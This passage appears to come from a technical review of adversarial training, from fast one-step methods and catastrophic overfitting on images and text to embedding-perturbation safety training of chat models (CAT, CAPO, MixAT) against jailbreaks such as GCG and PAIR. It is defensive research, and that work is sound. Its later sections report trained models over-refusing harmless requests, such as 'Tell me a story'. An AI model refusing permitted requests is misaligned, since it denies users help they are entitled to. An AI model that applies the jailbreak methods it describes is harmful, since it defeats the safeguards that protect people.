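FreeLB raised accuracy under attack on FEVER and SIQA and lowered it on the other two datasets. On SIQA, most of the gain seems to come from higher clean accuracy, since the FreeLB model kept 79% of its clean accuracy under attack and the undefended model kept 77%. On FEVER, FreeLB did make the model more robust, with 88% kept compared with 47% for the undefended model. On CSQA, the FreeLB model kept only 30%, while the undefended model kept 70%.

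These figures need some caution because the undefended model scored higher on HotpotQA under attack than without one, which should not happen if both scores come from the same questions. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that training on perturbed embeddings protects inconsistently against changes in text. They also tested a method that removes the strongest common direction from the model's internal representation of a text. Accuracy under attack with this method was between 70.5% and 76.3% on all four datasets.

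The radius may have contributed to FreeLB's uneven results. FreeLB's original settings suited BERT and RoBERTa. Without knowing the distances between embeddings in LLaMA 3, we cannot tell whether the training covered a meaningful part of the space between words.

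## 2020–2025: is one step enough for text?

FreeLB++ took 30 gradient steps per update on AGNEWS, while the fast gradient method always takes one. The extra steps allow larger perturbations, but otherwise they help only if the loss curves enough within the radius to send a single step in the wrong direction. By 2018 most image researchers had concluded that the loss does curve this much, because networks trained with one step had no resistance to attacks that used more. They reopened the question in 2020, and researchers working on text took it up from 2022.

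### A random start brings the single step back

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made a small change to FGSM. They draw a random perturbation $\eta$, with each coordinate uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, take one sign step of size $\alpha$ from there, and clip the result to the permitted range:

$$\delta = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x+\eta))\big).$$

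They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 (8 of the 255 brightness levels). Under a 50-step PGD attack, a network trained with ordinary FGSM had 0% accuracy. The random start raised this to 44.0%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.1%. With a step of 16/255, accuracy was 0% again.

Wong and colleagues conclude that their method is as effective as PGD training, but their results don't quite support this. Their one-step training matched the 45.8% that Mądry and his co-authors had reported for seven-step PGD, but PGD reached 50.7% when they gave it the same modern training schedule. One-step training took 12 minutes and PGD took 69, so the single step gave most of the robustness in about a sixth of the time.

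### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also called this drop to zero robust accuracy "catastrophic overfitting". The network first becomes moderately robust, then loses that robustness, often within a single pass through the data.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded such a collapse on CIFAR-10. Until about the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the linear approximation was very good. Then the network learned to defeat the one-step attack specifically, and its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% while its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%.

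To find out what had changed, they measured how much the gradient turns within the radius:

$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\; \nabla L(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is random noise. If the loss is linear within the radius, the gradient is the same everywhere and the alignment is 1. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch of the collapse. After that, the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the gradient a short distance away, and a step along it no longer found the worst case.

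The collapse can also occur in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not identify individual filters responsible for the collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the collapse with a one-step attack other than FGSM.

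They also proposed a simpler explanation for the success of the random start. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it shows the network perturbations from the whole permitted region, while FGSM only ever produces the corners. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every PGD perturbation to a corner during training, the network was just as robust (50.6% against 50.5%). What the random start does do is shorten the perturbation, because the noise and the step partly cancel and clipping removes some of the rest. In $d$ dimensions, its typical L2 length is

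$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

For $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ this is about $0.89\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, compared with $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ for plain FGSM. At a radius of 8/255, the random start should therefore help about as much as shortening the FGSM step to 7/255. When training was stopped before any collapse, the two gave nearly the same accuracy under attack, 45.6% with the random start and 45.4% with the shorter step alone, while the full step alone gave 36.4%. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the image, where the linear approximation is more accurate.

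### Remedies, and how well they work

The random start only postpones the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments it raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under attack was 0%. Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss, which forces the loss to stay nearly linear within the radius. These are their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs without early stopping:

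| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Under PGD | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3 | 45.1 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2 | 48.4 | 68.7 | 9.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 33.2 |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both radii, while two PGD steps did not at the larger one. But ten-step PGD still beat GradAlign by 2.4 points at 8/255 and 4.3 at 16/255. GradAlign also needs second derivatives, so training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

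de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got similar robustness at a third of GradAlign's cost. They add noise of up to twice the radius to the image, take a full FGSM step from the noisy image and skip the clipping. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at much the same remedy by removing parts of GradAlign until only the noise remained. This is awkward for the idea that shorter perturbations are what prevents the collapse, since these perturbations are longer than those from the random start. Local linearity survives better as an explanation. de Jorge and colleagues found that the loss around an image stayed smooth with their method and became distorted when FGSM failed.

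A third approach gives shorter steps to images with large gradients, which Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) found are the most likely to set off the collapse, in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*. On a small network at 8/255, their method took a quarter of the training time of ten-step PGD and reached nearly the same accuracy under a strong suite of attacks, 45.4% against 46.0%. A radius that is safe for one network can be too large for another. On a larger network at the same radius, the random start collapsed to 0%, while the adaptive step reached 48.7% and PGD 51.3%.

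Nobody has fully explained why the collapse happens. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues caused it by adding certain features to ordinary photographs (*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, 2022), but they still describe the mechanism as poorly understood. Work on the problem continues, and *SORA* (2026) introduces second-order attacks to fast training.

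In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) compared one-step and seven-step training. They again used images, but measured perturbations with the L2 norm, the usual one for text. One-step training was about three times as fast and gave higher accuracy against small perturbations but lower accuracy against large ones. They tested each network from its best epoch, so a later collapse would not show in their results.

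### Fast Adversarial Training for text

Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, argued for using a single step in text models. They based their method, FAT, on two measurements, each on 1,000 IMDB reviews. They perturbed the embeddings once with a single gradient step and once with several, and found that the two perturbations had the same sign on over 90% of the coordinates. They also found that perturbations of the same review in successive training epochs had the same sign on 77% to 97% of the coordinates.

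The first measurement suggested that more steps are redundant, and the second that the last epoch's perturbation is a useful place to start. For a text of $n$ words with $d$ numbers per embedding, FAT does the following at each update:

1. Recall the signs of the perturbation $\delta'$ that this text received in the previous epoch. In the first epoch, random signs take their place.
2. Form a small starting perturbation with those signs and random sizes:
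$$\delta_0 = \frac{u \odot \mathrm{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{nd}}, \qquad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,\, 0.05),$$
where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the embeddings plus $\delta_0$, and take one step of length $\varepsilon = 0.2$:
$$\delta = \delta_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$
4. Update the model on the perturbed embeddings alone, and store $\delta$ for the next epoch.

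This is the fast gradient method, except that it starts from the signs of the previous epoch's perturbation. Little carries over, because the starting perturbation has a typical length of only 0.029, about a seventh of the step. Huang and colleagues build on ATTA, an earlier method for images that also starts from the previous epoch's perturbation but keeps the whole perturbation.

For $N$ texts and $E$ epochs, FAT takes $2NE$ backward passes, while PGD with $T$ steps takes $NE(T+1)$. With five steps, one epoch of PGD takes as many passes as three epochs of FAT. Yang and colleagues therefore compared 30 epochs of FAT with 10 epochs of PGD training. They attacked 800 test texts per dataset, with these accuracies in per cent:

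| Model and dataset | TextFooler: PGD | FAT | BERT-Attack: PGD | FAT | TextBugger: PGD | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 26.3 | 70.8 | 21.3 | 55.1 | 52.3 | 75.0 |
| BERT, AGNEWS | 37.2 | 62.3 | 32.8 | 48.0 | 58.2 | 63.6 |
| BERT, QNLI | 28.1 | 48.3 | 24.0 | 33.0 | 33.8 | 44.3 |
| BERT, DBpedia | 66.5 | 92.0 | 51.8 | 81.3 | 79.9 | 92.9 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 49.4 | 74.4 | 36.5 | 55.1 | 46.8 | 76.8 |

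In QNLI, a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. Clean accuracy differed by at most half a point between the two methods, so it can't explain these gaps.

The fourth attack, GBDA, is a white-box method that uses the model's gradients to choose replacement words. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT to 0.4% on both IMDB and AGNEWS and 16.3% on QNLI. With FAT, BERT's accuracy under the attack was 46.8%, 26.5% and 42.3%. Yang and colleagues ran this attack only on BERT and did not include PGD training in the comparison. FAT helped much less against MAYA, an attack that also rephrases whole sentences. Accuracy on IMDB was 8.8% with FAT and 4.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

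Yang and colleagues took the PGD figures for BERT on IMDB, AGNEWS and QNLI from an earlier study instead of rerunning them. For RoBERTa, they ran PGD themselves, and FAT's lead on IMDB under TextFooler was 25 points, compared with 44.5 for BERT. Because the models differ, the smaller lead doesn't prove that the copied baseline was weak, but the RoBERTa and DBpedia results are safer to rely on.

### Most of the gain comes from longer training

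FAT differs from the PGD baseline in three ways: it takes one step instead of five, trains for three times as many epochs, and starts from the previous perturbation. These results under TextFooler, all for BERT, help separate them:

| Training | IMDB | AGNEWS | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 epochs | 26.3 | 37.2 | 28.1 |
| FAT, 10 epochs | 37.8 | 37.1 | 29.1 |
| FAT with a random start, 30 epochs | 67.3 | 60.8 | 44.8 |
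| FAT, 30 epochs | 70.8 | 62.3 | 48.3 |

After ten epochs each, FAT matched PGD on AGNEWS and QNLI and beat it on IMDB. The next 20 epochs added 33 points on IMDB, 25 on AGNEWS and 19 on QNLI. Starting from the previous perturbation added 1.5 to 3.5 points in this table. Across all twelve combinations of dataset and attack for BERT, it added 2.6 points on average, but on AGNEWS it slightly lowered accuracy under two of the three attacks. With 800 texts, each figure has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so I trust the overall pattern more than any single difference.

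The fairest test of the single step is a run on IMDB in which Yang and colleagues trained every method for 30 epochs. Under TextFooler, PGD did slightly better than FAT with a random start and slightly worse than FAT with its memory, but PGD took three times as long. So the single step does not make a model more robust than PGD does, but it loses very little robustness, and the time it saves can be used for the extra epochs. The run covers only one dataset and one attack, but it is good evidence that one step is enough in practice.

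It also casts doubt on older comparisons, because clean accuracy levels off after a few epochs while robustness keeps rising for much longer. Li and colleagues had also trained PGD for ten epochs in their benchmark, so some of the defences they tested may have looked weak because training stopped too early. However, Yang and colleagues do not report ordinary fine-tuning for 30 epochs, so it isn't clear how much robustness long training brings without any perturbation.

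An earlier version of the work, Yang, Liu and He (2024), *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, includes a variant that needs even less computation because it computes new perturbations only every second or third epoch and reuses the old ones in between. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 62.3% to 60.4% and 60.1% respectively on AGNEWS, and from 70.8% to 68.8% and 64.0% on IMDB. A reused perturbation is a poorer estimate of the current worst case than a fresh single step, but it still gave most of the protection. Training against word substitutions apparently does not need a very accurate solution to the inner maximisation.

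### One step from an altered text

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, had earlier combined the single step with actual word substitutions. Their method, GAT, runs a word-substitution attack on each training text. If the attack succeeds, GAT undoes the last replacement, which leaves a text one replacement short of fooling the model. It adds these texts to the training set and perturbs the embeddings of both the original and the altered texts.

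In a preliminary test on SST-2, a set of short movie-review sentences, a model trained only on successful attacks had about 15% accuracy on clean sentences. Training on the same texts with the last word change undone raised this to about 93%.

On IMDB, GAT reached 58.3% accuracy under TextFooler with a single FGM step, 50.7% with ten steps, and 59.0% when combined with 30 steps of FreeLB++. FreeLB++ alone reached 50.2% with 50 steps. These figures suggest that one step is enough once the starting text is well chosen, but chance or tuning may play a large part, because it is hard to see why ten steps should do worse than both one and thirty.

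The results on SST-2 are less favourable to the single step. Under TextBugger, accuracy was, in per cent:

| Texts added to training | No perturbation | One FGM step | FreeLB++, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| Successful attacks | 42.0 | 42.7 | 51.5 |
| Attacks with the last change undone | 44.4 | 49.0 | 53.8 |

Without added texts, one step gained 1.1 points and 30 steps gained 8.9. The altered texts account for more of GAT's improvement than the single step does. On DeBERTa, GAT with one step raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 53.7% to 54.6%, while 30 steps raised it to 60.4%.

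This looks like evidence that one step is not enough, at least on short sentences, but the 30 steps of FreeLB++ also produce longer perturbations. In addition, Zhu and colleagues trained every model for ten epochs, and FAT's results suggest that one-step training needs more. Neither GAT nor FAT compares one step with many on short sentences at the same perturbation length and number of epochs.

### Agreement in sign is not agreement in loss

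Yang and colleagues cite the 90% agreement in sign as evidence that the linear approximation is accurate, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. Whether the approximation is accurate is also a narrower question than whether one-step training works.

In an L2 step, a few coordinates can matter much more than the rest, but counting matching signs gives every coordinate equal weight. If all coordinates have the same size, 90% sign agreement means a cosine of 0.8 between the two perturbations. If the coordinates follow a joint normal distribution, it means a cosine of about 0.95, because the signs that differ mostly belong to small coordinates. The cosine is lowest when the signs differ on the largest coordinates. For example, if nine coordinates have size 1 and one has size 5, two perturbations that differ only in the sign of the large one agree on 90% of signs but have a cosine of −0.47.

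The normal case is probably closer to the truth, and a cosine near 0.95 would mean that the gradient's direction changed little during the search. A single step and a multi-step search could still reach different losses if the loss curves sharply in the remaining directions. A multi-step search that covers only a short distance will also agree with a single step almost automatically.

A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues compared one step with several only on models trained by ordinary fine-tuning and by PGD. Catastrophic overfitting arises in models trained with one step, so the approximation needs checking in those models. The checks would have to continue throughout training, because on images the one-step and multi-step losses were almost equal for about 20 epochs before the collapse.

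A direct test would measure

$$\frac{L(x + \delta_1) - L(x)}{L(x + \delta_K) - L(x)},$$

where $\delta_1$ comes from one step and $\delta_K$ is the worst perturbation that a long search from several starting points finds within the same radius. A value near 1 means that one step finds nearly all of the damage. A sudden fall during one-step training would reveal catastrophic overfitting. The papers on FAT and GAT do not report this ratio, or accuracy under a multi-step attack on the embeddings. FreeLB's designers ran 2,000-step searches on text models in 2019, but used them to compare training methods and not to see how much of the loss a single step would have reached.

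Indirect evidence suggests that the approximation remains accurate in FAT. Its perturbations are tiny. A step of 0.2, spread evenly over an average IMDB review of 268 words, moves each word by about 0.012, less than 1% of the average distance between words in BERT (1.48). TextFooler doesn't use gradients, so a model can't resist it just by making its gradients misleading. And when Yang and colleagues extended training to 40 epochs, robustness on IMDB fell slightly after the 30th, which they attribute to overfitting, but it didn't suddenly drop to zero.

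It is less clear whether one step is enough at larger radii. When Yang and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.4 to 1, accuracy under TextFooler fell, which could mean that a single step was starting to miss the worst case. But clean accuracy also fell, especially on QNLI, whereas the image networks that collapsed had higher clean accuracy than those trained with ten-step PGD. This difference makes it more likely that the perturbations had become too strong to train on. PGD training at the same radii would help distinguish the two explanations.

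## 2024–2026: embedding perturbations in the safety training of chat models

Adversarial training of a classifier is meant to preserve the one correct label for each training text. A chat model writes free text, and most requests have many good answers, so its developers want to preserve refusals instead. They train the model to decline requests for help with serious harm, and other people then look for manipulated prompts, called jailbreaks, that make it comply.

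Each safety example therefore has three parts: a harmful request $x$, a safe answer $y_s$ (usually a refusal) and a harmful answer $y_h$. The attacker looks for a version of the request that makes $y_h$ likely, much as Szegedy and his co-authors altered images in 2013 to get a chosen wrong label. The attacker may also add to the request or rewrite it completely, and so has far more freedom than when swapping synonyms.

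### The cost of searching over text

The direct approach is to search for jailbreaks during training and teach the model to refuse them. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2024 with a method called R2D2, which finds jailbreaks with an attack called GCG. GCG searches over individual tokens, the words and word pieces that a model takes as input. Like the word-substitution attacks on classifiers, it has to run the model many times.

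In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,570 forward and backward passes for each adversarial text in R2D2, and 20 in their method, which perturbs embeddings. Over a whole training run, they count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 234,000 for their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), and 553,000 for the variant CAPO. Their claim of at least 299 times less computation compares CAPO with R2D2.

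The difference in training time is much smaller. In *MixAT* (2025), Csaba Dékány and colleagues list 16 hours on eight A100 graphics cards for R2D2 and 6 hours 40 minutes on two for CAT, both for models with 7 billion parameters, so R2D2 used about ten times as much graphics-card time. R2D2 doesn't renew its adversarial texts at every update, which may explain part of why this difference is smaller.

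### Two losses and a perturbation

CAT keeps the losses that Mazeika and colleagues devised but replaces the search over text with PGD in the embeddings. Starting from the harmful request, it repeats the update

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(y_h \mid x + \delta_t))\big)$$

ten times. Each step makes the harmful answer more likely, and the projection $\Pi$ keeps every token's perturbation within an L2 radius $\varepsilon$. This differs from FreeLB, where the radius limits the whole text. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius relative to the average size of a model's embeddings, at 0.05 for Mistral-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B.

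The first loss trains the model to resist the perturbation:

$$-\log p_\theta(y_s \mid x + \delta) + \log p_\theta(y_h \mid x + \delta).$$

Minimising the first loss makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The second loss is the ordinary $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ on unperturbed everyday conversations, which keeps the model useful. Training used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one, and the safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that."

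The second term of the safety loss has no lower limit, because the log-probability of the harmful answer can keep falling. In early trials this term dominated training, and models stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore almost stops optimising each part of the safety loss once it passes a set threshold.

CAPO builds a stopping point into the loss itself. It adapts a method for learning from preferences between pairs of answers, and compares the model with a frozen copy $p_0$ of the original:

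$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_s \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_h \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y_h \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. The trained model's odds of giving the refusal rather than the harmful answer should then be $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the original odds, even when the request is perturbed. Raising them further does not reduce the loss. Because the loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour, CAPO does not need to train on ordinary conversations. The frozen copy always receives the clean request, because perturbing its input too made training unstable.

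### What is left of the linear approximation

CAT still uses the linear approximation from 2014, but only for one short step at a time, as PGD does. It uses sign steps, which suit the max norm, but limits the perturbation's radius in the L2 norm. If the gradient's coordinates are roughly normally distributed, a sign step achieves about 80% of the first-order effect of an L2 step of the same length. If the log-probability curves sharply within the radius, recomputing the gradient ten times matters more than this mismatch.

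Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using CAPO with a single step as long as the radius. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly more with the single step, by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. The difference in attack success is only four requests out of 40, which is too small to show that one step is better. The result suggests that the linear approximation from 2014 is still good enough here, though they tried it on only one model and against one attack.

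Training with the same loss but no perturbation lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 points on Gemma and raised it by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The protection therefore comes from the perturbations and not from extra training to refuse. The experiment did not include random perturbations of the same size, so it doesn't measure how much the gradient direction contributes.

### Fewer successful attacks and more refusals

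The main tests used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, so one request is worth 2.5 percentage points. GCG works at the level of tokens, while AutoDAN and PAIR produce complete, readable prompts. The table gives the success rate of each attack, accuracy on MMLU, the score out of 10 on the conversation test MT-Bench, and the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered:

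| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65.0 |
| | CAPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 |
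| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5 | 65.0 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75.0 | 60.0 | 87.5 | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99 |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 42.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95.0 |

(The results table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and the training settings identify it as CAT.)

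Robustness to perturbed embeddings transfers to text. CAT cut GCG's success rate to between 5% and 17.5% on every model, although training used no altered text. The transfer is surprising because the perturbations are small, while a jailbreak can add or replace whole sentences. Even a larger radius would not cover an added sentence, because the perturbations leave the number of tokens unchanged.

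CAT made no difference to PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-Mini and little on Mistral-7B, where PAIR still succeeded 77.5% of the time.

Xhonneux and colleagues call the transfer "strong" because the loss under embedding attacks has a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation was computed from only four models, all of them versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. It does not cover readable jailbreaks like PAIR's.

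The training also made models less useful in conversation, lowering their scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points out of 10. Multiple-choice tests like MMLU understate this because evaluators usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, the original Zephyr-7B refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308. R2D2 also refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely. The harmful requests used in training were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse that style of sentence.

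### Stronger and adaptive attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues ran one attack from the family that tailors its prompts to each model. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-Mini, but on none against the versions trained with CAT and CAPO or against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT. They used its designers' published commands, so nobody had adapted the attack to the new training.

They also attacked the embeddings directly. The trained models resisted better than the originals when the perturbation stayed within the training radius, but an attack with no limit on the perturbation broke every model. The success of the unlimited attack is partly reassuring because it shows that training had not simply made the gradients useless for finding attacks, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. But it also means that CAT offers no firm protection for a model with public weights, because an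 attacker who runs the model can feed it any embeddings.

Even the standard attacks give very different results when different groups run them. Dékány and colleagues retested the released CAT version of Zephyr-7B and measured a success rate of 42.5% for PAIR, where CAT's designers had reported 10%. For R2D2 they measured 7.5%, against 60% in the earlier results table, which reversed the ranking of the two defences under this attack. Both groups used 40 HarmBench requests, so sampling error is substantial, but it can't plausibly explain a change from 60% to 7.5%. Differences in how the groups ran the attack and judged the model's answers probably contributed too.

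Dékány and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, which counts a request as broken if at least one of several attacks succeeds on it. This is closer to how a determined attacker would work. On this measure, the released CAT model failed on 70% of requests, although GCG alone succeeded on 5%.

### Perturbing paraphrases as well

MixAT addresses the weakness against rewritten prompts. In half of the training batches, it first replaces the harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. If $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases, the permitted inputs are

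$$\{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The embedding search thus starts from points that a perturbation of the original request could not reach. In the other half of the batches, it starts from the request itself, as in CAT.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded, and the percentage of requests answered from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusal. LAT, latent adversarial training, perturbs the vectors inside the model instead of the embeddings:

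| Model | At least one attack: original | CAT | LAT | MixAT | Harmless answered: original | CAT | LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 38.4 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 63.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 15.0 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 78.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 82.5 | – | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | – | 47.2 |

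Embedding perturbations alone give little protection against an attacker with several methods, as the CAT column shows. On Llama-3-8B, CAT reduced the share of broken requests only from 90% to 82.5%. MixAT does much better, by a margin well beyond sampling error. It also protects against TAP and PAIR, two prompt-rewriting attacks that were not used in its training.

Training on paraphrases alone was not enough. On Zephyr-7B, it left GCG with a 55% success rate, compared with 12.5% for both CAT and MixAT. Paraphrases protected mainly against rewritten prompts, while perturbations protected mainly against token searches. Combining the two in the same example also seems to help. On Llama-3-8B, a version trained on them separately failed on 37.5% of requests, compared with 25% for MixAT, though the difference is only five requests.

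Dékány and colleagues describe the result as the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but that claim needs qualifying because the models refuse many harmless requests. After MixAT training, three of the four models refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. After CAT training, two did, and the other two answered exactly half or just over half. CAT-trained Zephyr-7B answered at least 95% of the much easier set of 40 harmless requests, so the earlier test had missed most of the problem. Part of the gain in robustness may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

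MixAT cost about $11 to train on Zephyr-7B, compared with $20 for CAT, because it ran for 300 updates instead of 760, although each update took about one and a half times as long. Adding some GCG texts lowered the share of requests on which attacks succeeded from 15% to 7.5%, but raised the cost to $80. On Llama-3-8B, reusing attacks computed on the original model raised the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5%, so the attacks have to be updated as the model changes.

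### A theory of the transfer to text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why training on perturbed embeddings should protect against changes to the input. They prove a result for a system much simpler than a chat model. Its prompt contains $N$ example vectors, each with a numerical answer, followed by a new vector whose answer the model must predict. An embedding matrix transforms the vectors, and a transformer without the usual softmax in its attention then makes the prediction.

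During training, an adversary perturbs the embedding of each worked example by at most $\varepsilon$. At test time, a different adversary changes the last $M$ examples themselves, before the embedding, by at most $\rho$ each. Fu and Wang bound the expected squared error under the second attack:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

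The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger training radius $\varepsilon$ increases the denominator, which lowers the bound on the error from changed inputs. In this sense, training with perturbed embeddings protects against changes to the input.

Fu and Wang overstate this result when they say it "clearly explains" why CAT works on real models. The proof assumes a particular starting point for training and an embedding with no more dimensions than the input. The training it analyses minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. The attacker in the proof can only shift numbers within a fixed distance, while a jailbreak replaces or adds tokens.

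The radius also matters only when it is comparable to the smallest singular value. If $\sigma_{\min}$ were 1, the radius of 0.05 used in their experiments on language models would lower the first term by less than 0.001%.

Another possible explanation for part of the robustness is that the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero as the radius grows. This follows from the model's formula when the embedding matrix is fixed. In the limit, the model predicts zero for every question, whatever the attack. The constant $O(1)$ in the bound allows for the resulting error. A chat model that refuses everything is robust in the same way, so a bound on the error under attack needs to be accompanied by a separate measure of usefulness.

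The theory also led Fu and Wang to a new regulariser. Very large singular values raise the numerator of the bound, and very small ones lower the denominator, so their method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values:

$$\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2.$$

They tested six models against six attacks, four of them token-level and two prompt-level, on 100 harmful requests with five attempts each. Usefulness is the percentage of comparisons a model won against an older OpenAI model, adjusted for the length of the answers. The attack figures here average the six success rates:

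| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

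CAT lowered attack success on all six models, but it also cut Mistral-7B's win rate from 91% to 16%. Fu and Wang conclude that their regulariser gives a better trade-off. It made two models much more useful but slightly less robust, and two more robust but slightly less useful. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2B, were slightly less robust on average and also less useful, by 16 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

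The two methods also differ in the weight of the safety loss, which Fu and Wang set to 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. The smaller weight could preserve usefulness even without the singular-value regulariser. Varying $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 had little consistent effect, which they attribute to the optimiser. Running CAT with a weight of 0.1 would show whether the regulariser itself contributes anything.

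### Reweighting hard examples

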